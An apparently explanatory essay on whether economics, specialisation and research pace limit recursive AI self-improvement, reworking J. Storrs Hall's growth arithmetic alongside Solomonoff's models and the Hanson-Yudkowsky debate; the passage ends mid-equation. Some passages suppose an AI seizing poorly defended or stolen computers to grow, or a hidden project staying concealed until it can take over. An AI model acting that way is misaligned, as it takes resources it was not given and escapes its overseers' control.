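# Would the economy, specialisation and the pace of research limit recursive self-improvement of AI?

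## Recursive self-improvement and the question of its speed

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Human researchers may still do nearly all the work, or none of it. The main dispute is over speed. Some writers have expected an AI that reaches human level to far surpass people within days. Others think research is slow for reasons that intelligent machines cannot remove: experiments take time, computing power costs money, and every laboratory buys most of what it needs from others.

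The classic argument comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make". He thought it more likely than not that it would arrive within the twentieth century, according to a passage reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*.

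The date was wrong, but a more interesting problem is that Good's argument includes no rate of improvement. His premises give each machine the ability to design a better one, but don't specify how much better it would be or how long the design would take. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines could keep improving forever and the total gain would still never exceed twice the first improvement.

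### Existence, acceleration and speed

It helps to pull three questions apart: whether the loop exists at all, whether it accelerates, and how fast it runs.

For most of the history of AI, experience suggested that no such loop existed. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, the field's founding meeting, had listed self-improvement among the topics for study. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist Hall (2007) recounts how programs that learned from experience then failed to learn outside an area their makers had set in advance. Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that came closer than most to open-ended learning, eventually stalled. Many researchers came to call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall replied that although no single person gets cleverer without limit, the scientific community keeps extending what it can learn, and a machine with human-level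 intelligence could in principle imitate the whole community.

AI already helps to improve AI, which is the weak form of recursive self-improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, lists early cases in which AI found better procedures for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, which is much of the work of running an AI model. The essay uses "recursive self-improvement" broadly, for anything from slight assistance to full automation, whether the process fizzles out or explodes. Others reserve the term for AI that improves itself without people. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), means systems that design, build and train their successors "on their own". The broad sense is more useful for questions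 of speed, because AI can start to affect the pace of research long before research stops needing people.

Even if AI helps to improve AI, the effect may be only a modest boost. Let A stand for the capability of the best AI, and suppose that A increases at a rate of k × A^p, where k is a constant and the exponent p expresses how strongly better AI speeds up the next improvement. With p = 1, growth is exponential, so A doubles at regular intervals. With p between 0 and 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p above 1, each doubling takes less time, and A reaches infinity on a finite date. Hardly anybody expects capability to become infinite, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats this result as a sign that some limit missing from the equation must take effect first. The important period is the one before that limit, and an "intelligence explosion" is recursive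 self-improvement in which the rate of progress itself keeps rising for a substantial period.

In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the Dartmouth participants, gave a simple model of acceleration. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI takes over the research behind the doubling. After the first doubling the AI researchers work twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then half a year, then a quarter, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that, in practice, chip-making has needed more and more researchers and capital to keep its pace, and that no factory can produce a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time.

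Hall did not believe in this kind of acceleration. He argued in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* that positive feedback produces exponentials and never singularities, and that even if the whole Earth turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential with a very high exponent could describe the explosion. The example works because each fission takes about as long as the last and sets off about as many others. Solomonoff's computers are different because each cycle is shorter than the last. Both cases involve feedback, so finding out which one AI research resembles requires evidence about the research itself.

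Speed is a separate matter from acceleration. A quantity that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, even though its doubling time never shortens. A quantity whose doublings take 100 years, then 50, then 25 accelerates just as Solomonoff's computers do, but it needs 175 years to double three times. Writers on AI call the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it a "takeoff". A hard takeoff takes something like hours, days or weeks. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* defines a soft takeoff as one in which the AI improves itself over years or decades.

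### Moore's law and growth rates

The usual yardstick for speed is Moore's law. As the computer scientist Steve Omohundro states it, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The idea goes back to a 1965 proposal by Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip-maker Intel. People also use the name more loosely for the long-run exponential rise in computing power per chip or per dollar, with a doubling time of one to two years. Hall's 2007 paper uses the fast end of that range, a thousandfold gain in ten years, or one doubling a year.

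Doubling times are easy to picture but awkward to calculate with, so most models use a continuous growth rate, g. A quantity with growth rate g grows by a factor of e^g each year, where e is about 2.718. Its doubling time in years is ln 2 ÷ g, or roughly 0.693 ÷ g.

Hall's later calculation implies g = 0.6 for Moore's law. At that rate, a quantity grows by a factor of e^0.6, or about 1.8, each year. It doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.6 = 1.16 years, or about 14 months, and grows by a factor of e^6, or about 400, over ten years. Since g is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, a quantity that doubles every year has g = ln 2 = 0.69, and one that doubles every two years has g = 0.35.

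A growth rate g of 0.6 means growth of 82% a year, not 60%, because the growth compounds within the year as well as between years. Small differences in g become very large if they last. Ten years at 0.35 give a factor of about 32, and ten years at 0.69 give about 1,000, so a forecast depends greatly on which version of Moore's law the forecaster uses.

When two quantities are multiplied, their continuous growth rates add. If chip speed doubles every two years (a rate of 0.35 a year), and better programming halves the computing that a task needs every two years (another 0.35), then the number of such tasks a machine can do per hour grows at 0.69 a year and doubles every year.

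### Bottlenecks, substitutes and complements

Very few things depend on a single fast-growing ingredient. Amdahl's law, a rule in computer design named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, five for calculations that a machine can speed up and five for work that it cannot. A machine that calculates ten times as fast brings the job down to five and a half hours. An infinitely fast machine brings it down to five, so the job runs at most twice as fast. In general, if a share f of the work becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s) times as fast.

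Hall thought that the same rule governs economies. In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 1* he described a business with computer-controlled lathes. The price of the computer may halve every year, but the business gains little if the lathe, floor space and power cost as much as before. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has applied the rule to programming in AI laboratories. He argues that if other work is a strict bottleneck and takes up half of the staff's time, no speed-up in coding can more than double the amount of code they produce. Some of his colleagues disagree with the assumptions.

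There is room to disagree because the slow part of a job is rarely as fixed as Amdahl's law assumes. People rearrange their work to use more of whatever has become cheap. How far they can do so depends on whether the inputs are what economists call complements or substitutes. Two inputs are complements if more of one makes the other more valuable, as with lathes and lathe operators, and substitutes if one can do the other's job. A machine can be both at once. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Robin Hanson observes that machines complement human labour when they get better at the jobs they already do, and substitute for it when they take over human jobs. He expects the first effect to dominate at first, so that wages rise with the productivity of computers. Later the second effect can dominate, and wages fall.

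The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily producers can replace one input with another. If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, producers increase their use of it relative to the other by roughly σ%. At σ = 0 they cannot change the proportions, so more of one input alone adds no output, just as a second driver adds nothing to a one-seat lorry. At very high values, either input can replace the other almost completely.

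The effect on output is large. Economists normally calculate output from two equally weighted inputs, X and Y, as (½X^ρ + ½Y^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ. In the table, both inputs and output start at 1, then X grows while Y stays at 1. For σ = 0, 1 and infinity, the figures are the values the formula approaches.

| σ | Output when X grows 100-fold | Ceiling if X grows without limit |
|---|---|---|
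| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | none |
| 2 | about 30 | none |
| infinite | 50.5 | none |

When σ is below 1, the scarce input always puts a ceiling on output. At σ = 0.5 the ceiling is two, as for the ten-hour job. When σ is 1 or higher there is no ceiling, although adding more of the abundant input may still bring sharply diminishing returns. If X is the labour of AI researchers and Y is the computing power they need for experiments, a modest change in σ determines whether a research field stalls or keeps growing.

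### Hall and the overnight takeoff

J. Storrs Hall worked in computer design and nanotechnology before turning to AI. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists a doctorate in computer science from Rutgers University in 1994, a dozen years as a systems architect there, and the invention of "Utility Fog", an imagined material made of a swarm of tiny robots. He published the book *Beyond AI* in 2007 and was president of the Foresight Institute, an organisation best known for promoting nanotechnology, in 2009 and 2010. His calculation of the speed of self-improvement dates from "Engineering Utopia", a 2008 paper for the first conference on artificial general intelligence. He presented it again in February 2009 in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*.

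Hall was arguing against a fear common among transhumanists at the time. They worried about a "seed AI", a program that starts out modestly but can rewrite itself. Each version would be better at rewriting than the last, and a hyper-intelligent machine might appear "literally overnight", before anyone could react. Hall accepted that intelligence can improve itself, and wrote that humanity has done so throughout its history, through writing, the printing press and the scientific method. But he expected a change on the scale of the computer and internet revolution, spread over about ten years, and he tried to show with a few lines of arithmetic why it could not go much faster.

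Some of his earlier reasons no longer hold up. In 2007 he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, "not programmers", and gave this as one reason for calm. But programming was one of the first professions in which AI was put to serious use. Another of his reasons does not depend on that forecast. He held that unlimited self-improvement needs a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, which takes longer to assemble than one clever program.

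Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a more famous version of the same dispute late in 2008. In a long series of blog posts, they debated whether generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, a leap nicknamed "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and later material. Hall's essays drew on Hanson's work on economic growth, and Yudkowsky commented on one of them with links to the debate. The AGI Conference's *Conference Schedule* for a 2009 workshop lists Hanson on the economics of AI, Hall in a debate about whether AI would bring war or utopia, and a panel on hard takeoff.

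None of them had a working self-improvement loop to observe. By December 2026, AI writes most of the code at leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. At Anthropic, AI's share of the code rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026). Researchers can now measure what Hall had to assume, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a first attempt to do so using a company's internal data.

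## J. Storrs Hall's estimate of the fastest possible rate

In his February 2009 essay for the Foresight Institute, Hall began by estimating that 1% of Americans were scientists or engineers, and that 1% of those worked in fields related to cognitive science. That came to 30,000 people in a population of roughly 300 million. He attributed the whole rate of improvement in AI at the time to them, and guessed that perhaps ten times as many people were responsible for the progress of computer hardware and software in general. He admitted that the margin for error was wide, partly because many cognitive scientists work outside the United States.

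The essay almost certainly draws on "Engineering Utopia", although Hall did not name the paper in it. The programme of the 2008 conference, AGI-08, lists only one other paper by him, "Variac", which describes a design for an AI system. "Engineering Utopia" was part of an AGI-08 workshop on the social, ethical and future implications of such systems. It is eight pages long in the proceedings, according to the *AGI 2008* entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science.

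### What one researcher contributes

Hall then assumed that these 30,000 people together improve their models of intelligence at the rate of Moore's law, and he divided that rate equally among them to get a "productivity coefficient" of 0.00002 per person. He didn't show the division, but a Moore's law rate of 0.6 a year fits, since 0.6 ÷ 30,000 = 0.00002. Any rate between 0.45 and 0.75 would round to the same coefficient, but only 0.6 reproduces his later results.

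A coefficient of 0.00002 means that one researcher working alone would improve AI by 0.002% a year and would take about 35,000 years to double its performance.

Hall then supposed that somebody builds an AI as capable as one human researcher, and he measured time from that moment, which meant he didn't have to predict when such a machine would arrive. He set its productivity at one human equivalent, although many people expected a program to be unusually good at rewriting programs, including itself. He argued that the hard part of programming is designing the concepts behind a large system, which takes the full range of human abilities, and that programmers would already have automated anything much easier. He thought many stories of an overnight takeoff were circular, because the machine seemed to start with the superhuman abilities that the process was supposed to produce.

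On these assumptions, the new AI adds one researcher to the existing 30,000, and it may not be able to do research full time. An AI that has to pay for its own power, space and equipment can reinvest no more than its profits, and Hall assumed a profit margin of 10%. That is still 1,000 times the share of effort that he thought society put into AI. An AI in a laboratory might get its equipment free, but AI laboratories had little to give. He thought an AI running on stolen computers would be unlikely to reinvest more than 10% either. At 10%, the yearly gain falls to 0.0002% and the doubling time rises to about 350,000 years.

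Hall claimed that large errors in his estimates would not change the conclusion. If the AI devoted all its resources to improving itself, and sustaining Moore's law took only 300 researchers rather than 30,000, each researcher would contribute 0.6 ÷ 300 = 0.002. The AI would improve itself by 0.2% a year and need about 350 years to double, while the chips on sale double in power every 14 months. Hall concluded that such a machine would do far better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware.

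The arithmetic is right, but the result is nearly true by definition. Hall divided a community's rate of progress by the number of its members, so one more member was bound to add only a 30,000th. The calculation can't rule out an AI worth a thousand researchers, or one that its owners copy a thousand times. Hall had made the same point without numbers in *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, a chapter of his 2007 book. He argued there that one AI computer scientist adds one more scientist to a field already trying to improve AI, and that progress speeds up noticeably only when the machines' total effort begins to rival that of the human community. He thought an earlier boost would probably come from people, since a visible breakthrough would attract money and talent to the field.

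### A community without a ceiling

Hall had another reason to think in terms of communities. In his 2007 paper, he asked whether any learner can go on improving without limit, a property he called universality. An individual human may not have it. People store things in long-term memory slowly, that memory is probably finite, and they age and die. They can also get stuck, because a mind has to favour some kinds of explanation over others to learn quickly, and a mind that favours the wrong kind may never find the right one.

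The scientific community does not have these problems, or at least not permanently. Its members have different biases, so when most of them are wrong a maverick may still be right, as Alfred Wegener was about continental drift. New paradigms eventually replace old ones. Science has already gone far beyond anything evolution prepared the human brain for, such as by replacing the natural belief that the ground stands still with the idea that planets move through space. From this Hall concluded that a human-level machine that imitated the whole community could improve itself without limit.

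This last step is weaker than it looks, because a community escapes its errors through differences among its members, whereas 30,000 copies of one program start with the same knowledge and leanings. Their makers would have to give them different training or experience before the copies could behave like a scientific field. Even if the argument succeeds, it addresses only how far improvement can go. Hall needed a different thought experiment to estimate how long it would take.

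### Thirty thousand copies

Hall called the example "fanciful". The 30,000 researchers create an AI that can do their work, make 30,000 copies of it, and resign. Their salaries go towards renting commercial servers to run the copies.

On the first day nothing changes, because 30,000 human equivalents have replaced 30,000 humans. This assumes that one salary is enough to rent the computing power for one human-level AI. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall estimated that only the top ten or so supercomputers could run such an AI, and each cost millions of dollars. So the experiment can only begin after computing prices fall a lot.

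From then on, two things make the community grow. The salary budget stays fixed while computing gets cheaper at the rate of Moore's law, so it pays for more copies or faster ones. That contributes a growth rate of 0.6. The copies also study intelligence and use what they learn to improve their own programs, so they get more thinking out of each unit of computing power. Hall found this effect much harder to quantify, but "a few studies" suggested a very rough parity between software improvement and Moore's law, so he used 0.6 again.

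Continuous growth rates add, so the number of human equivalents after t years is

N(t) = 30,000 × e^(0.6t) × e^(0.6t) = 30,000 × e^(1.2t).

The community reaches about 100,000 human equivalents after one year, 330,000 after two and 12 million after five. After ten years it reaches 4.9 billion, which Hall rounded to 5 billion. That is nearly three-quarters of the world's population when he published the essay.

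Better hardware alone would bring the community to only 12 million in ten years. The other factor of 400 comes from software, so the result depends heavily on the part of the calculation for which Hall had the least evidence.

### Checking the arithmetic

Two of Hall's published results imply the same exponential growth rate of 1.2 per year. He gave an 11-fold gain after two years, and e^(1.2 × 2) is 11.0. Growing from 30,000 to 5 billion in ten years also requires that rate.

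A third result, Hall's growth rate of "approximately 300% per year", does not fit. At a rate of 1.2, the community grows 3.3-fold each year, an increase of about 230%. Hall may have confused growing to roughly 300% of the original size with growing by 300%. Or he may have used a rounder figure for Moore's law. In the preceding essay of the Foresight Institute series, he put "Moore's Law-like rates" at 70% to 100% a year, a range that includes the 82% corresponding to g = 0.6. At 100%, hardware and software would each double every year, so the community would quadruple, an increase of exactly 300%. But it would then grow 16-fold in two years, not 11-fold, and pass 31 billion in ten years.

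Hall also made a smaller mistake in explaining the 11-fold gain. He wrote that after two years each human equivalent of processing power would do 11 times as much programming as a person. It would do 3.3 times as much, because a fixed amount of processing power benefits only from better software. The 11-fold gain is in the amount of programming each of the original salaries would buy, which also reflects cheaper hardware.

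The choice of doubling time matters far more than either slip. Hall's 14 months is on the fast side, since people more often quote 18 or 24 months for Moore's law. Only the 14-month row in the table reflects Hall's own figures. The other rows are recalculations that use his formula with different doubling times and still assume that software improves as fast as hardware.

| Doubling time of Moore's law | Combined growth rate | Yearly multiple | Gain after two years | Human equivalents after ten years |
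|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.39 | 4.0 | 16-fold | 31 billion |
| 14 months (Hall) | 1.20 | 3.3 | 11-fold | 4.9 billion |
| 18 months | 0.92 | 2.5 | 6.3-fold | 310 million |
| 24 months | 0.69 | 2.0 | 4-fold | 31 million |

"Moore's law" normally refers to doubling times of either one year or two years, yet the outcomes differ by a factor of 1,000. Hall's figure of 5 billion is therefore much less informative than it looks. Even the slowest row describes dramatic growth, with a research field doubling in effective size every year for a decade.

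The head count, by contrast, hardly matters here. If 3,000 researchers resigned instead of 30,000, the community would reach each subsequent size about 23 months later. The figure of 1% of 1% of Americans is therefore one of the least important in the calculation for the 30,000 copies, although it looks the weakest.

### Hall's case for an upper bound

Hall called this growth rate "an upper bound on possible self-improvement rates given current realities". He argued that the scenario already includes most of what believers in a hard takeoff assume. Its machines are extremely productive programmers and improve their own programs. He thought the scenario also included nanotechnology, because Moore's law would require it before many years passed.

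Hall expected the real rate to be lower, mainly because technologies tend to follow S-curves. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) gives the usual formula, X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is the level of knowledge or technology, X′ is its rate of increase, r sets the pace and K is the most that anyone can achieve. Growth is almost exponential while X is far below K. Yearly gains are largest when X is half of K, then shrink towards zero. An industry can keep growing exponentially for longer by moving from one S-curve to the next, as computing did when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Hall pointed out that each move takes search and experiment, and disrupts social and intellectual arrangements that had worked well.

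He also expected the slowest component to hold back the rest, in line with what he called the "Amdahl's Law of Singularity". Processors, memory, disks and communications improve at different rates. Suppose an AI needs processors and memory in fixed proportions, and memory improves at 0.3 a year instead of 0.6. Once memory is the bottleneck, hardware as a whole improves at 0.3, and the combined rate falls from 1.2 to 0.9. Over ten years that would produce about 240 million human equivalents, a twentieth of Hall's figure.

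Institutions are a further obstacle, since no real profession will resign all at once and hand its salaries to its replacements. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, Hall also predicted that early human-level systems would be slow, inexperienced and full of bugs, and that developers would need years of practice with them. He thought a decade would most likely pass between the first general self-improving AIs and AIs significantly more capable than people.

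These are all reasons for a rate below 1.2. To show that 1.2 is an upper bound, Hall also needed to rule out reasons for a higher rate, and he did not. In his scenario, the research community grows 160,000-fold in ten years, but software keeps improving at the same yearly rate as it did with the first 30,000 researchers. This is hard to reconcile with a coefficient based on a fixed contribution from each researcher. It also seems to conflict with Hall's earlier statement in the same Foresight Institute essay that cheap AI labour would increase the number of minds working on cognitive science and hardware, and so increase the rate of progress.

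### Models in which the rate itself rises

In Solomonoff's model of ever-shorter doublings the rate does rise, at a pace that depends on spending. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined a computer science community of about 10,000 people joined by a growing number of machines. His model has two equations:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

In the first equation, c is the size of the community, counting people and machines, with the human community set at 1. R is yearly spending on AI, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. The community therefore grows faster when computing is cheap. The second equation makes the growth rate of x proportional to c. Solomonoff chose A = 0.173 so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years while c is 1. When c reaches 2, the doubling time falls to two years.

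With R = 1, a year's spending at the initial prices would buy machines equal to the whole human community, and c becomes infinite in less than five years. With R = 0.1 it takes about 11 years, and with R = 0.01 more than 21. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally, but he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within those 11 years.

Hall's constant rate is faster than that cautious reading and would multiply the community about 540,000-fold in 11 years. Solomonoff's process accelerates, but it starts slowly because he assumed hardware that initially doubled every four years, rather than every 14 months as Hall did, and left out better software.

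The robotics researcher Hans Moravec reached similar conclusions with simpler equations, which Sandberg sets out. Moravec assumed that computer speed rises exponentially with the world's stock of knowledge. If a fixed number of people produce knowledge without help from computers, the stock grows linearly and computer speed grows exponentially, as in ordinary Moore's law. If computers produce the knowledge, computer speed reaches infinity at a finite date. Moravec considered his first assumption far too optimistic, but he found that several weaker ones also led to infinity. Hall's scenario has computers do the research instead of people, yet it keeps the steady exponential growth that Moravec derived for people working alone.

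In the models he reviewed, Sandberg found that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce growth much faster than exponential. He noted that some economists choose equations for the growth of knowledge specifically to exclude an explosion. He thought this unjustified, because a model can describe the near future well and still fail later. Hall's constant rate is thus a special case, which holds only if the growing number of researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of research. His figure is too high if difficulty grows faster than that, and progress could exceed it if difficulty grows more slowly.

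In *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, Hall (2013) called Solomonoff's model arguably the first formal mathematical model of the technological singularity and offered a revised version of it.

### What the estimate takes for granted

Hall's two conclusions, about the lone AI and about the 30,000 copies, rest on seven assumptions:

1. An AI on its own gains more by selling its work and buying improvements than by trying to improve itself.
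2. The understanding of intelligence advances at the rate of Moore's law, and better software contributes as much as better hardware.
3. One researcher's salary pays for a copy that does one researcher's work, and twice the computing power does twice the work. Here Solomonoff suspected that Hall's kind of estimate would be too low, because the parts of one large machine can share ideas far more fully than separate scientists can.
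4. The growth rate stays constant, however many researchers there are and however hard the remaining problems become.
5. All the rented computing power goes into running the AI researchers. Their experiments use none of it, and no stage of the work has a minimum duration.
6. People do all the research until the day they resign, and none afterwards.
7. Chip-makers outside the field keep cutting the price of computing at the same pace, and can supply as much of it as the salaries will buy.

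## Whether an AI does better to trade than to improve itself

Hall's advice that a lone AI should work as an accountant depends on the first of his seven assumptions, that such an AI gains more from trade than from research on itself. In his Foresight Institute essay, he treated the AI as a business with a 10% profit margin to reinvest, which must decide, as an investor would, which use of the money brings the best return.

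Hall thought that an AI that knows little about hardware should do whatever it does best, perhaps improving software, and buy its hardware. An AI that is expert in hardware can sell hardware designs, and Hall thought it should do only that and buy its software improvements, rather than rebuild itself unaided.

Even an AI that is better than everyone else at every task can gain from trade. Economists call this principle comparative advantage and usually credit it to David Ricardo. Suppose an AI can produce either 12 software improvements or 6 chip designs in a year, while a chip company can produce either 2 software improvements or 4 chip designs. The AI is better at both, but it has to give up two software improvements to make each chip design, while the company gives up only half of one. If they swap one for one, the AI gives up only one software improvement for each chip design, and the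 company gives up one chip design for each software improvement instead of two.

### The receding break-even point

Hall allowed one exception: an AI that grew large enough to match Moore's law by its own efforts could sensibly give up trade. He didn't say how large, but the size can be calculated from his coefficient. Each human equivalent adds 0.00002 a year to the growth rate, or 0.000002 if it reinvests only a tenth of its effort. At the lower figure, matching a rate of 0.6 takes 0.6 ÷ 0.000002 = 300,000 human equivalents. An AI that starts as one human equivalent and grows at 0.6 a year reaches that size after ln 300,000 ÷ 0.6 = 21 years, provided the required size doesn't change.

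The table repeats this calculation with other assumptions. The last row shows the extreme values Hall used to test his conclusion. None of the break-even figures are his.

| Share of effort reinvested | Researchers needed to sustain Moore's law | Break-even size in human equivalents | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30,000 | 300,000 | 21 |
| 50% | 30,000 | 60,000 | 18 |
| 100% | 30,000 | 30,000 | 17 |
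| 100% | 300 | 300 | 9.5 |

If the rest of the market stood still, Hall's argument would only delay an AI's self-sufficiency by a decade or two. But Hall expected the market to improve too. An AI may get better at making chips, for example, but Intel will also get better at making them. Once human-level AI is cheaper than a person, he argued, the cost of labour would fall at Moore's law rates, so more and more minds would work on cognitive science and hardware, and the whole market would improve faster.

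An AI reaches the break-even size for self-sufficiency when its own research matches everyone else's combined. At 10% reinvestment, that size is 300,000 human equivalents, which do as much research as the field's 30,000 full-time researchers. If the AI and the field grow at the same rate, an AI that starts below the break-even size never reaches it, because the ratio between them stays the same. By the time an AI had grown from one human equivalent to 300,000, the field would have grown to 9 billion researchers and the break-even size to 90 billion human equivalents.

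Hall concluded that trade would always be the better choice, and that an AI working alone would fall further behind the market over time. This follows if the AI grows no faster than the rest of the field and the others sell what they discover. He did not argue for either condition at any length.

Hall also overlooked a problem with the accountant's salary. In Foresight Institute's *Early Retirement*, written after the 2009 workshop, he expected an AI that cost a million dollars in 2020 to cost a thousand in 2030 and one dollar in 2040. If any number of cheap AIs can keep accounts, competition will push the accountant's fees down about as fast as the price of its hardware. An hour of its work will then buy roughly the same amount of computing every year. Trade still beats solitary research, since the accountant can put its profits into more machines, but to grow as fast as Moore's law it needs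 something to sell that its competitors lack.

### Hanson on self-sufficiency

The economic case against a lone AI is older than Hall's version. In *Dreams of Autarky*, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or economic independence. His examples included space colonies, refrigerator-sized factories that could make any ordinary consumer product, and computer programs with broad common sense. He suspected that futurists make this mistake because human minds evolved in small tribes that made nearly everything they used. Modern people, by contrast, are rich because of a worldwide division of labour that they barely notice.

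Hanson criticised the idea of a "local singularity", in which a small group makes sudden advances, uses them to make further advances, and grows strong enough to take over the world before anyone can stop it. He said that this requires an unusually self-contained technology. Progress in it must depend only on advances in the same area, a small group must be able to keep producing those advances, and they alone must be enough to give the group overwhelming power. He knew of no technology that met these conditions. Historically, isolated regions grew more slowly than connected ones. Hanson also anticipated Hall's moving target when he observed that small isolated groups keep getting more capable, but so do small groups that trade.

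He estimated that manufacturing took about 15% of economic output and the equipment for it about 5%. Nanotechnology could directly make only the equipment cheap, so by itself it would leave most of the cost of manufacturing in place. He wrote more generally in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that a tractor or a building may have thousands of parts, and that even a spectacular improvement in one usually does little for the whole.

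The collection by Hanson and Yudkowsky opens with a business plan that Hanson invented in November 2008. An imaginary company, UberTool, has found a set of tools that improve one another in a loop, where tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. UberTool may sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements to itself and uses them to make its toolmakers more productive. It plans to stay hidden until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history have changed the growth rate of the world economy.

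Hanson's real-life comparison was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have saved the team, because useful tools depend on thousands of small insights that accumulate among a large community of builders and users.

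Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure differently. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he wrote that Engelbart's inventions did not speed up his engineers enough to produce the next round of inventions. Both explanations fit the history, so Engelbart's failure does not show which is right. If Yudkowsky is right, an AI that does the engineering itself might have the strong feedback that Engelbart's team lacked, but if Hanson is right, it would still lack the community.

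Sandberg offered a reason for specialisation that does not depend on markets. As knowledge grows, no individual can master all of it, so people specialise, and it takes larger and larger groups to use the whole. It is hard to dispute that this holds for people, since a scientist may spend a third of a lifetime reaching the edge of one field. It applies less clearly to AI. *Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008) contrasts a thousand scientists who between them have read every paper in a field with a single mind that has read them all and can connect their contents directly.

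Language models have moved some way towards that single mind. One model can answer questions about law, chemistry and programming, and its developers can copy all of that knowledge in minutes. Hanson had instead expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single module that could pass for human in conversation. But the breadth of language models weakens only one of the reasons for specialising. A model that has read every published paper on chip-making still lacks the factory, the machines and the engineers' unwritten knowledge.

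### Yudkowsky's replies

Two days after Hall published his essay, Yudkowsky left a comment under it. He made no new argument but said that he and Hanson had discussed the matter at great length, and he linked to their posts. One of them, *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December 2008), argues that a process good at improving other processes should either stall or take off once it is turned on itself, and that steady progress at a human pace is extremely unlikely. Another, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, is a thought experiment about chip designers who run on their own chips. These two posts concern how strong the feedback from self-improvement would be, and do not explain why an AI would refuse to buy chips from Intel.

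*Hard Takeoff*, which he also linked, bears more directly on trade, because the AI in it may rent its computing power. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a cluster of a thousand processors, improving itself so slowly that it would need another fifty years to carry out the changes it already has in mind. It then gets far more computing power, perhaps by taking over poorly defended computers. It might instead find a service to sell with practically unlimited demand, rent huge amounts of computing, and use only half of it to pay the bills. If 10,000 times as much computing made its research only ten times as fast, the fifty years of work would take five, and every improvement it found would apply to 10,000 times as much hardware.

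This AI sells services and buys computing, as Hall recommended. But while the accountant uses new hardware to do more accounting, Yudkowsky's AI puts half of it into research on AI. Hall had framed the decision as a choice between trade and self-improvement, but an AI can evidently use trade to pay for self-improvement. The example requires a service that customers will buy in vast quantities, and in 2008 Yudkowsky could not point to one. He also gave no evidence for the tenfold gain in speed.

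His other objection, from a December 2008 post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, was that trade has its own costs. If only comparative advantage mattered, he remarked, nobody would be unemployed, because everybody has some task at which hiring them would pay. In practice employers have to train people, supervise them and check their work, which sometimes costs more than the work is worth. An AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would face that problem with all of us. It would have little reason to spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human, only to get a slow and probably mistaken answer.

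This objection only partly answers Hall. It gives a fast AI a reason to stop hiring human thinkers, but not to stop buying chips or electricity, since those don't require lengthy explanations. Hall also expected the AI to buy better software, and Yudkowsky had a stronger objection to that. He expected AIs of different designs to have great difficulty sharing improvements to their minds. If so, a given AI may be unable to use much of the better software on the market.

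The evidence on how easily AI systems can share what they have learned is mixed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of the predictions in the debate, gives Hanson a slight edge overall and counts Yudkowsky's view that sharing would be difficult against him. Developers routinely reuse parts of one neural network in another, and they can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Several readers of the review objected that merging generally needs two networks with a common starting point, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch. Others pointed to a cruder method that works across designs, which is to train one model on text written by another. Hobbyists had improved Meta's LLaMA models this way, using text from OpenAI's more capable GPT-4.

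### Improvements that are not for sale

The technical obstacles to sharing may matter less than the commercial ones. A developer with a better training method can sell it, or can keep it and sell only the results. Ben Hoffman, in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, built a model around this choice. An AI project needs hardware, H, which anyone can buy, and software, S, which it has to develop for itself. Its intelligence depends on both:

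I = S^α × H^β

The exponents α and β express how much each input matters. The project puts a share A of its effort into software and spends the rest earning money for hardware. Both inputs grow in proportion to the effort behind them:

dS/dt = b × I × A

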